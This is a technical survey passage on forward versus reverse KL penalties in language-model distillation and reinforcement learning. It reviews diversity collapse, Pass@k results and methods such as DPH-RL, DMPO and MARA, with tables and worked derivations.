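By 2026, on-policy distillation was a common stage in training reasoning models and agents. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite the technical reports of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as evidence of a shift toward supervising text generated by the model being trained, or close variants of that text. This shift concerns which model generates the text, so it does not establish that all three developers chose reverse KL. Of the three, Qwen3 has the best-documented cost, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines result as independent confirmation of Qwen3's recipe.

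In research and open-source tools, reverse KL is the usual choice. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) credits MiniLLM and Thinking Machines Lab with formulating on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL reward. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026) added on-policy distillation to Miles, a framework for training language models, as a reverse-KL signal that developers can use alone or with a task reward. In LMSYS's first experiment, a student learned to produce shorter reasoning from its teacher, with no task reward and no loss of performance. Both were based on the same 35-billion-parameter model, so the purpose was no longer to compress a large model into one too small to reproduce it.

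The direction of the KL may matter less in on-policy distillation than in the obstacle example. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the method works when the student and teacher have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher has abilities the student lacks. In successful runs, the two models increasingly agreed on a small set of likely tokens that held 97% to 99% of the probability. When two distributions are close, their forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, because the two formulas differ only in terms that shrink faster than the divergence. Direction still matters at positions where the models disagree sharply, but those become rarer as training succeeds.

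### The change of training text

The main objection to crediting reverse KL for its best-known successes is that those experiments also changed the training text. MiniLLM's baselines learned from fixed text with forward KL, while MiniLLM learned mostly from student-written text with reverse KL. Thinking Machines Lab compared the same two combinations of text and objective. The essay *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* attributes the promise of on-policy distillation to two factors, who writes the text and how much feedback each response receives, and does not include the direction of the divergence.

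Reverse KL over whole responses is an average over student-written text. This is a good reason to combine reverse KL with training on such text, but it does not show that mode-seeking causes the improvement. Forward KL at each token also works on student-written text, as DAgger and generalized distillation demonstrate, and Agarwal and colleagues obtained their largest gains over standard methods that way. FAIRL supports the same conclusion in robotics, where forward KL did as well as reverse KL once training included the learner's own states.

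The narrower claim that the mode-seeking direction itself helps rests on the small problems that Ke and colleagues solved exactly, the instruction-tuning result, and the better summaries that mode-seeking students wrote at full temperature. One would expect it to help in these settings, because the learner is weak, many answers are acceptable, and there is little need to produce more than one. Reverse KL is a less obvious choice when the teacher spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL then gives unstable training signals and reduces diversity, and they add a forward-KL term to counter this.

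## The case for mass-covering penalties against diversity collapse

A distilled student can skip some of its teacher's answers and lose little. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from a model that already gives varied answers, and training often removes much of that variety. Several research groups partly blame the standard reverse-KL penalty and propose penalties that make the model preserve the range of answers it could give before training.

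### Fewer kinds of answer after training

Researchers first noticed the loss of diversity in RLHF. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues, first posted in 2023, for the finding that RLHF lowers output diversity. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy among the characteristics of RLHF models and notes that they may also lose the well-calibrated probabilities that pretraining often gives.

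When the reward comes from an automatic check, researchers usually look for a loss of diversity in Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with such rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

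Pass@1 can rise while Pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average Pass@1 is 17.5%, and its average Pass@128 is nearly 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, Pass@1 rises to 45%, but Pass@128 drops to 56% because the model now has only a 12% chance of solving the second problem at least once in 128 attempts.

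Lucky guesses could inflate Pass@k in mathematics, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible.

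Pass@k is only a proxy for variety, since a model that solved every problem in just one way would score 100%. A falling Pass@k directly shows that the model no longer solves some problems within k attempts. This can happen late in training with almost no gain in Pass@1. In a run by Chen and colleagues, continuing from the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth raised Pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

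### What a reverse-KL penalty leaves unprotected

Suppose the reference model solves a problem in five equally common styles, all correct. After training, the model gives one style a probability of 0.996 and each of the others 0.001. The reverse KL from the model to the reference is 1.58 nats. Its maximum here is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so a complete collapse onto one style would increase the penalty by only about 0.03 nats. The forward KL is already 3.92 nats and grows without limit as the probabilities of the other four styles approach zero.

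The two penalties also differ in how strongly they push the model to recover a lost style. Let p be the style's probability under the reference and q its probability under the model, and suppose the model's probabilities are a softmax over one score per style. Gradient descent on forward KL raises the lost style's score at a rate of p − q, which is 0.199 here. On reverse KL, the rate is q times the sum of log(p/q) and the current reverse KL, which is 0.007 here and shrinks toward zero along with q. Sampling adds to the problem, because standard training estimates the reverse penalty from the model's own answers, and a group of 16 answers contains any given lost style less than 2% of the time.

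Developers also tend to set the penalty's weight very low. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001. At that weight, collapsing from five styles to one incurs a penalty of about 0.0016 units of reward, while a correct answer earns 1.

A reverse KL penalty is smallest when the model equals the reference, with all five styles intact, so the penalty alone would not cause the collapse. Chen and colleagues describe a more likely cause. Training samples the more probable correct answers more often and so reinforces them more often, which makes them more probable still. On this account, the reverse penalty only weakly resists the collapse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a stronger criticism in *The Choice of Divergence*, writing that reverse KL "actively accelerates this decay".

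To test how well the KL penalty works, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its AIME 2024 score began to fall. They then resumed training with that checkpoint as the reference model and the penalty's weight, β, set between 0.001 and 1. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. After 100 further steps, reverse KL was drastically smaller in the runs with larger β, but forward KL had shrunk much less and was still disproportionately large.

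The gap is consistent with the model losing abilities the reference had, but such a gap can also appear when a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the reference is right 40% of the time, and training raises this to 99.9% without changing the mix of correct answers. The reverse KL is then 0.91 nats and the forward KL is 3.47 nats, even though the model has lost nothing useful. The falling AIME scores are better evidence that the model lost something useful.

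### Generation with Distributional Control

One way to protect variety is to write it into the target. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) introduced GDC, whose explicit target can include pointwise requirements, which apply to every text (such as a ban on curse words), and distributional requirements, which apply to the texts as a group (such as half of all biographies being about women).

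The method first looks for the distribution p that meets the requirements and is closest to the original model a, as measured by KL(p || a). The paper calls this the forward KL, but this report calls it a reverse KL because the average is taken over the new distribution rather than the reference. If 10% of the original model's biographies are about women, the solution reaches 50% by multiplying the probability of each of those biographies by 5 and that of every other biography by 5/9. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

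A second stage trains a model to match p by minimizing forward KL, with an adaptive technique to speed convergence. In experiments on GPT-2, GDC did better than strong baselines on divergence from the original model, fluency and diversity taken together. Forward KL suits this stage, and covering all of p is safe because p already excludes the unwanted text. A forward-KL penalty toward the starting model lacks this protection because it also pushes the trained model to cover the starting model's mistakes.

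### How DPH-RL divides the prompts

Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), the method of Li and colleagues, applies the penalty only to prompts the starting model has already mastered. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt eight times. If at least six answers are correct (seven for the stronger Qwen model), it answers the prompt once more, and the prompt counts as mastered if that answer is also correct. In the main database experiment, 2,248 of 8,958 prompts met this standard.

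On unmastered prompts, the model trains on reward alone, because a penalty would hold it close to a reference that usually fails. On mastered prompts, it trains only to stay close to the reference, using the answers saved in advance, because more reward training would gain little and could do damage. Each step combines 2,048 fresh answers to unmastered prompts with 256 saved ones.

Let u be the probability of a saved answer under the current model divided by its probability under the reference. The two main versions of DPH-RL average these losses over the saved answers:

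Forward KL: −log u

Jensen–Shannon: ½ [u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)]

The forward loss rises without limit as a saved answer's probability approaches zero, and it keeps falling when u, the ratio of the answer's current probability to its saved probability, goes above 1. With one saved answer per prompt, it is lowest when the model always gives that answer. The Jensen–Shannon loss is lowest at u = 1, where the answer is as probable as before, and it never exceeds 0.35 nats for an answer the model has dropped. It therefore penalizes dropping an answer less but does not reward memorizing it. Both losses need only saved answers and their saved probabilities, so the reference model does not have to run during training.

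### Results in database queries and mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL, a language for querying databases, using the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. Two baselines ran without a KL penalty. These were GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each answer's reward with its group's average, and DAPO, a later variant. A third baseline added a reverse-KL penalty to DAPO's settings. "Single answer" below is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely token, and the mathematics column averages Pass@k with k between 8 and 64.

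| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| DAPO with reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

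On Bird itself, forward KL did no better than reverse KL at Pass@16, and every trained model scored below the untrained one. DPH-RL outperforms the baselines mostly on tasks outside the training data. On Spider, its two versions lost 7.5 and 9.1 points of Pass@16, while the baselines lost between 12.6 and 16.5. In mathematics, the DPH-RL versions lost almost nothing.

Adding the reverse KL penalty to DAPO raised Pass@16 on both SQL datasets and lowered it only in mathematics, so the table does not support the claim that reverse KL accelerates the collapse in every case.

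After training on mathematics, Llama's average Pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO and 49.6 with reverse KL, but only to 54.4 with the forward-KL version of DPH-RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose with every method, from 65.4 to about 68 for the baselines and between 70 and 71 for DPH-RL. Some of these differences come from very few problems, since an AIME test has 30 questions and solving one more raises its score by 3.3 points. For a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, Pass@16 on Bird was 79.8 before training, 79.2 with DAPO and 81.9 with the Jensen–Shannon version of DPH-RL.

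Li and colleagues also checked which of the problems the untrained Llama model had solved within eight attempts it could still solve after training. The baseline-trained models solved only about 85% of them. Chance accounts for part of the shortfall. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt solves it within eight attempts 57% of the time, so even the untrained model would miss some of its earlier successes if tested again. The baselines did worst on Spider. With reverse KL, the model kept most of its abilities on Bird, but on Spider it did about as badly as with GRPO.

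The most direct test of variety used a model built to write SQL in five styles. After training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question. With a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while with forward KL the model kept far more of the original mix of styles.

### Rehearsal on saved answers

In an appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing their forward KL is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of saved answers. This is experience replay, an old remedy for forgetting in which a model keeps practicing examples from earlier training. Years before, RLHF developers used a similar method, mixing the pretraining objective into RLHF, without needing an argument about the direction of KL. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, this substantially reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that alignment training can cause.

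Comparing DPH-RL with the reverse-KL baseline cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the methods differed in more than the direction of the KL divergence. The baseline penalized the model on all prompts, used fresh answers, and continued reward training on prompts the model had already mastered. DPH-RL penalized the model only on mastered prompts, used saved answers, and did no reward training on those prompts.

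The same paper has a better comparison. The α-divergences run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. Li and colleagues tested three of them with the same split, saved answers and penalty weight as the forward-KL version, so only the divergence changes from the second row of this table onward.

| Penalty | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, standard setup | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
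| α = 0.2, saved answers | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5, saved answers | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.8, saved answers | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL, saved answers | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

In mathematics, α = 0.2 already closes about three-quarters of the gap between the first and last rows, although the divergence there is still close to reverse KL. Most of that gain probably comes from the split and the saved answers. On Spider, the new setup alone gained nothing, and all of the improvement, more than 5 points, came as the divergence moved toward forward KL. The direction of the divergence therefore seems to matter, but less than the headline comparison suggests, and the evidence comes from one model trained on one dataset.

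Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that collapse comes from overtraining on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated Pass@256 is almost exactly 1, so further training cannot raise Pass@256 but can still narrow the range of the model's outputs. In their run, the share of training weight on problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. When they trained only on problems with no observed successes, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. DPH-RL also removes the easiest problems from reward training, which might help regardless of the penalty used.

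Two DPH-RL variants help separate the effect of rehearsal from that of removing easy prompts from reward training. The first cut the Jensen–Shannon weight from 0.2 to 0.01, which leaves little besides reward training on unmastered prompts. It scored 80.8 on Spider at Pass@16, compared with 76.7 for DAPO and 84.1 at the full weight, so removing the easy prompts may explain about half the gain. On Bird, it scored slightly below DAPO. The second variant used every prompt for both reward training and rehearsal. Its Pass@16 scores of 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider were the best of any version, so rehearsal evidently protects coverage even when reward training continues on mastered problems.

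ARMOR, the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, also supports the case for mass-covering penalties, although it has no KL term. It adds a correct answer from the reference model to each group of answers that the model trains on. It also computes the update as if the model and the reference had generated the group jointly, which permits larger changes where the reference assigns high probability. Adding the reference answers was enough to stop the decline, while the second change alone raised the peak but did not prevent the eventual collapse. With both changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three competition benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8%, and its Pass@16 rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. Sampling the extra answers increased the compute needed to generate text by about 25%.

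A defender of forward KL can fairly reply that forward KL amounts to rehearsal in practice, because the divergence is an average over the reference's samples. The choice of divergence was similarly entangled with the choice of training data in distillation, where reverse KL was combined with training on the student's own text.

### Preserving bad answers

Mass-covering penalties can preserve the reference model's errors. If the reference model answers a question wrongly 25% of the time, forward KL is lowest when the trained model is also wrong 25% of the time. Reverse KL also discourages change, but the model can drop the wrong answers for a penalty of only 0.29 nats.

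DPH-RL avoids most of this by saving only correct answers to mastered prompts. Li and colleagues say they want to preserve the diversity of correct solutions, not the noise of incorrect ones. With this filter, the model is trained to match the reference restricted to correct answers rather than the full reference. This makes the penalty on these prompts much like the divergence GDC uses to fit a model to an explicit target.

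Rehearsing correct answers can still hold a model back. The variant that rehearsed every prompt had the highest Pass@16, but its single-answer accuracy on Bird was 57.4%, below GRPO's 58.5%. For a hard prompt, the saved answer might be the only success in eight tries. The researchers suggest that the model could satisfy both the reward and the penalty by copying that answer, without learning to solve the problem. They recommend rehearsing only prompts that the starting model gets right eight times out of eight. With the Jensen–Shannon loss, this rule put only 8% of the data in the mastered group, and the trained model still beat GRPO and DAPO on every SQL measure.

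The filter also depends on a reliable checker, which exists for mathematics and SQL but not for essays or advice. Without one, a forward-KL penalty would preserve whatever faults the reference model has.

### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the reverse KL implicit in reward maximization, between the model and a target distribution that favors high-reward answers. This is separate from the penalty toward the reference model, which is set to zero in all the paper's experiments. Computing forward KL to the target would require samples from it, which are impractical to get. The paper's method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), therefore approximates forward KL within each group of eight answers that the model has just written.

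The target gives answer i a share of the group proportional to exp(15 r_i), where r_i is its reward. An answer with a reward of 0.9 gets about 4.5 times the share of one with 0.8. The model's own share for each answer is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the usual GRPO loss. It uses squared error instead of forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can explode when the model gives an answer almost no probability.

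DMPO was tested mainly on problems with a huge number of valid solutions but few good ones, such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio below compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization problems in text, quality ratio | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Optimization problems in images, quality ratio | 38.4 | 43.1 |
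| Six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy | 42.5 | 44.5 |

On the image problems, the quality ratio with 16 attempts reached 58.3 for DMPO and leveled off at 51.9 for GRPO. *Beyond Mode Collapse* takes this as a sign that DMPO's extra attempts produce different solutions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit for image generators in *TMPO*, where a related group-level method increased diversity by an average of 9.1% over earlier methods.

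These gains in quality are real, but mass-covering probably does not explain them. The matching loss used alone scored 38.5, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's throughout training. The researchers interpret the lower entropy as "structured diversity", meaning varied strategies carried out with confidence, but they did not count strategies directly.

Averaging per token also undermines the analogy with forward KL. Giving one answer 4.5 times the share of another requires its log-probability to be 1.5 nats per token higher. Over 400 tokens, a typical length in these experiments, that makes the whole answer e^600 times as probable. A model that matched the target perfectly would therefore keep equally good answers of equal length equally probable, but would practically eliminate any answer that is slightly worse. The group also contains only answers the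 model has just written, so a solution it has stopped producing never enters the target.

DMPO changes the target distribution as well as the direction of the KL divergence. If a single answer scores highest, plain reward maximization has only that answer as its target, and minimizing forward KL to that target would also train the model to give that answer every time. DMPO's target leaves some probability for lower-scoring answers, which alone could preserve variety under either direction.

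## The case that the reward target matters more than the direction

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target usually matters more than the direction, so the doubt about DMPO applies to reinforcement learning more widely. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either direction of KL, so they first work out which distribution would maximize the training objective. In common settings that distribution has one dominant peak, so successful training reduces variety.

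In this argument, a distribution is multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. This is stricter than keeping the reference model's variety, because a high-reward answer that was rare before training would have to become common.

### The odds between two answers

Under a reverse-KL penalty, the optimum G is the reference model tilted by exp(R/β). For two answers to the same prompt, the normalizing constant Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

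G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) exp(R₁/β)] / [π_ref(y₂) exp(R₂/β)]

Taking logarithms gives

log [G(y₁) / G(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (R₁ − R₂)/β

The optimal log odds are the reference model's log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. No other answer affects them.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the reward difference divided by β is 100, so the odds are e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1. A reward model could easily score two good essays 0.1 apart for reasons that don't matter to readers, and the optimal policy would then almost always produce the higher-scoring one. At β = 0.1 the odds are only 2.7 to 1, but weak answers also remain more likely, and one whose reward is 0.5 below the best answer's is only 148 times less likely than the best.

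If the two rewards are equal, the second term is zero at every β. This is the usual case in mathematics, where a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and the same holds under a forward-KL penalty. Lowering β doesn't change this ratio, but adding an entropy bonus reduces it. With weight η on entropy, the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) exp(R/(β+η)), which multiplies the log odds between equally rewarded answers by β/(β+η). If η equals β, odds of 15 to 1 become about 4 to 1.

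With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimum raises the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time and β is small, each correct solution becomes about 20 times as likely. At the optimum, then, pass@k on the training problems could not fall for any k. Yet Yue and colleagues found that trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts. The optimum explains why rare solutions stay rare relative to common ones after reinforcement learning, but not why they disappear. That must come from training that stops short of the optimum, limits on what the model can represent, or poor generalization to new problems.

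### Where the preference flips

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, there is one value of β at which the optimum makes them equally likely:

β = (R₂ − R₁) / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible tokens and two peaks in the reward. The familiar peak has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05. The better but rarer peak has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula gives 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In training with a reverse-KL penalty, the preferred peak did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The log-odds formula gives the size of the preference at each setting:

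| β | Optimal odds, familiar peak to better peak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 to about 10 billion |

The odds stay within 2 to 1 only while β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. Below that range, the model favors the better answer by more than 2 to 1, and above it, the familiar one. The β at which two answers are equally likely differs from pair to pair, so a developer who trains on thousands of prompts cannot find one β that keeps all the good answers to every prompt.

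### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the objective is

J_fwd(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y) / π(y)]

Raising π(y) slightly increases the reward term at the rate R(y) and reduces the penalty at the rate β π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum the sum of these rates must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the objective. Calling the common value Λ gives

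R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and so π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ must exceed the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Λ has no general formula, but it is easy to find in small cases. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), and the reward is 1 for "left" and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, Λ is 1.7 and the forward-KL optimum is about (0.70, 0.01, 0.29), close to the reverse-KL optimum of (0.72, 0.01, 0.27). At β = 0.25, the forward penalty gives (0.89, 0.004, 0.11) and the reverse penalty gives (0.98, 0.001, 0.02).

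The difference between the forward and reverse penalties grows as β falls. For two equally familiar answers with rewards 0.1 apart at β = 0.001, the forward penalty favors the better answer by about 200 to 1, and the reverse penalty by e^100 to 1. Both optima have one dominant peak, as GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize, but the weaker answer still turns up in a few hundred samples under the forward penalty and almost never under the reverse. The choice of direction therefore has a large effect on the odds between answers whose rewards differ slightly, though it has none when their rewards are equal.

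The two penalties also differ in how they treat answers that the reference model never gives. If such an answer earned a higher reward than any the reference model can produce, the forward-KL optimum could put probability on it, while a reverse-KL penalty would rule it out.

The same rates show why this objective is not a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. Suppose such a target h existed. Raising π(y) reduces KL(h || π) at the rate h(y)/π(y). For this to match the rate for J_fwd, up to a scale c and a constant d, h would have to satisfy

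h(y) = [c R(y) + d] π(y) + c β π_ref(y)

The right side contains π(y) unless every answer has the same reward, so the supposed target would move with each update. The gradient of J_fwd is the sum of the ordinary reward gradient, averaged over the model's own answers, and β times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's answers. Only the second term is a forward-KL fit, and its target is the reference model, including that model's mistakes.

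### Changing the reward or the reference

If the optimum depends only on the product π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), a developer can even out the good answers by giving the rare ones slightly more reward. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer, either as a fixed score or as an upper percentile of each batch. Among the sampled answers that pass, the one most probable under the reference model becomes the anchor z. Every answer y that passes then gets the reward

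R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the optimal policy cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β). The change in reward can be tiny. If the reference model gives one correct answer 90% of the time and another 10%, then at β = 0.01 a bonus of 0.01 × ln 9, or about 0.022, makes the rarer answer equally likely. The cancellation is exact only for the reverse KL penalty, but in simulations MARA evened out the peaks under both the forward and reverse penalties.

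The simplest language-model test used a prompt asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. In most runs, the model learned the format. Across several random seeds and values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers almost equally often in many runs. This result held for both forward and reverse penalties, with no loss of correctness.

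The experiment supports MARA more clearly than it supports the diagnosis. The two numbers earn equal rewards, so the ordinary optimum keeps the base model's odds between them. A run that gives only one number therefore favors it more than the optimum does, unless the base model almost never wrote the other number.

A second experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 10,000 chat prompts with a reward model. A different reward model then scored ten sampled answers to each prompt in a separate creative-writing test. RLOO, one of the baselines, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

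| Training | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest test reward and the most varied wording. But variety of meaning, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the answers, fell under every kind of training and was lowest for reverse-KL MARA. Reverse-KL MARA's lead over RLOO in the number of distinct answers could be chance, because the counts have standard errors of about 0.25. The two versions of MARA differ by more than that lead, which would weaken the claim that direction is secondary, but this difference could also be chance.

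MARA also increased the number of promising molecules that a chemical language model found in 10,000 evaluations, from 6,569 to 6,834 in one task. The advantage depended on the reward scale. On the hardest task, MARA found 1,235 molecules and the baseline found 1,098 at one scale, but at another MARA found 1,404 and the baseline found 1,488.

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) changes the same product through the reference model. It keeps the reverse-KL penalty but multiplies the reference model by a guide function q(y), which adds log [q(y₁)/q(y₂)] to the log odds. Its best version makes q larger for responses that pass through points where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, on the theory that lines of reasoning diverge there. Multiplying the reference model by q is equivalent to adding β log q(y) to the reward, as expanding the penalty shows.

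On three sets of competition mathematics problems, SAGE raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average Pass@1 from 26.6% with GRPO to 28.4%, and its Pass@256 from 71.4% to 72.9%. Switching GRPO's penalty to forward KL gave 26.5% and 72.7%. Reshaping the reference, as SAGE does, therefore matched changing the KL direction on Pass@256 and did better on Pass@1. These gaps are small compared with the variation between random seeds, and GRPO's usual penalty code can accidentally produce a forward-KL gradient, which would make the comparison less clear. A keyword search of correct solutions to AIME problems found proof by contradiction in 3.3% after SAGE and 0.8% after GRPO, which suggests that SAGE brought back a rare method.

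### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The "1 or 2" runs raise the question of how training can narrow a model further than its optimum would. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, answer it by following the probabilities during training. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes through a softmax and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. If a_i is outcome i's reward minus the current average, the log odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

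p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The factor p_i reflects the feedback that Chen and colleagues describe, in which common answers get more reinforcement. Two correct outcomes with the same reward have the same a, which equals the current share of wrong answers. The more common outcome's lead therefore grows as long as any wrong answers remain.

Suppose a model starts with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. Solving the equations shows how the odds between the two correct answers grow:

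| Accuracy | Odds between the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 13 to 1 |

With any KL penalty toward the starting model, the optimum would leave the odds at 1.5 to 1. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable, and that KL penalties and entropy bonuses only oppose it. "Inevitable" is too strong for the penalized objective, whose optimum does not collapse onto one of several equally good answers. But a reverse-KL penalty does little to raise the probability of an answer that has become rare, so training can narrow the model long before the penalty restores the balance.

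The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. This cancels the factor p_i, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the method estimates the probability from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples, with a floor on the estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards.

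They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers, all of them listed. All three methods below used a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. FlowRL is a rival method designed to match a whole distribution of outcomes. The figures are the percentages of the valid answers that each trained model produced within the same sampling budget.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
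|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

This effect is larger than most changes of KL direction have produced, and it came without changing the penalty. The method needs a way to tell when two responses are the same outcome, which is easy for a causal graph and hard for an essay. It is also sensitive to settings such as group size. With the floor at 0.2, recovery of causal graphs was 17.6% with groups of 4 samples, 43.9% with 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.

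In a small grid world, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training, then almost always reached the one with more paths, despite an entropy bonus. Inverse probability scaling kept the two outcomes balanced, although the model still settled on a few paths to each.

### When one strategy wins

A model rarely produces the same response twice, so variety in its reasoning depends more on groups of similar responses. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define a strategy as a set of responses that training pushes up or down together. In a test on mathematics problems, these sets largely matched solution methods that a person would recognize.

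One theorem shows that without a penalty, GRPO and two of its variants very probably concentrate almost all of a prompt's probability on one strategy, if accuracy stays between 0 and 1 and the training settings are typical. A second theorem shows that high accuracy across varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Together, the theorems would explain why accuracy sometimes rises for a while and then drops abruptly.

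A third theorem shows that under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if its reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β. The two optima derived above show that this holds in both KL directions, though the required gap differs. If the reference model uses two strategies equally often, the better one gets 99% of the probability once the reward gap reaches about 4.6β under a reverse penalty and about 50β under a forward one. At β = 0.001, those gaps are 0.0046 and 0.05.

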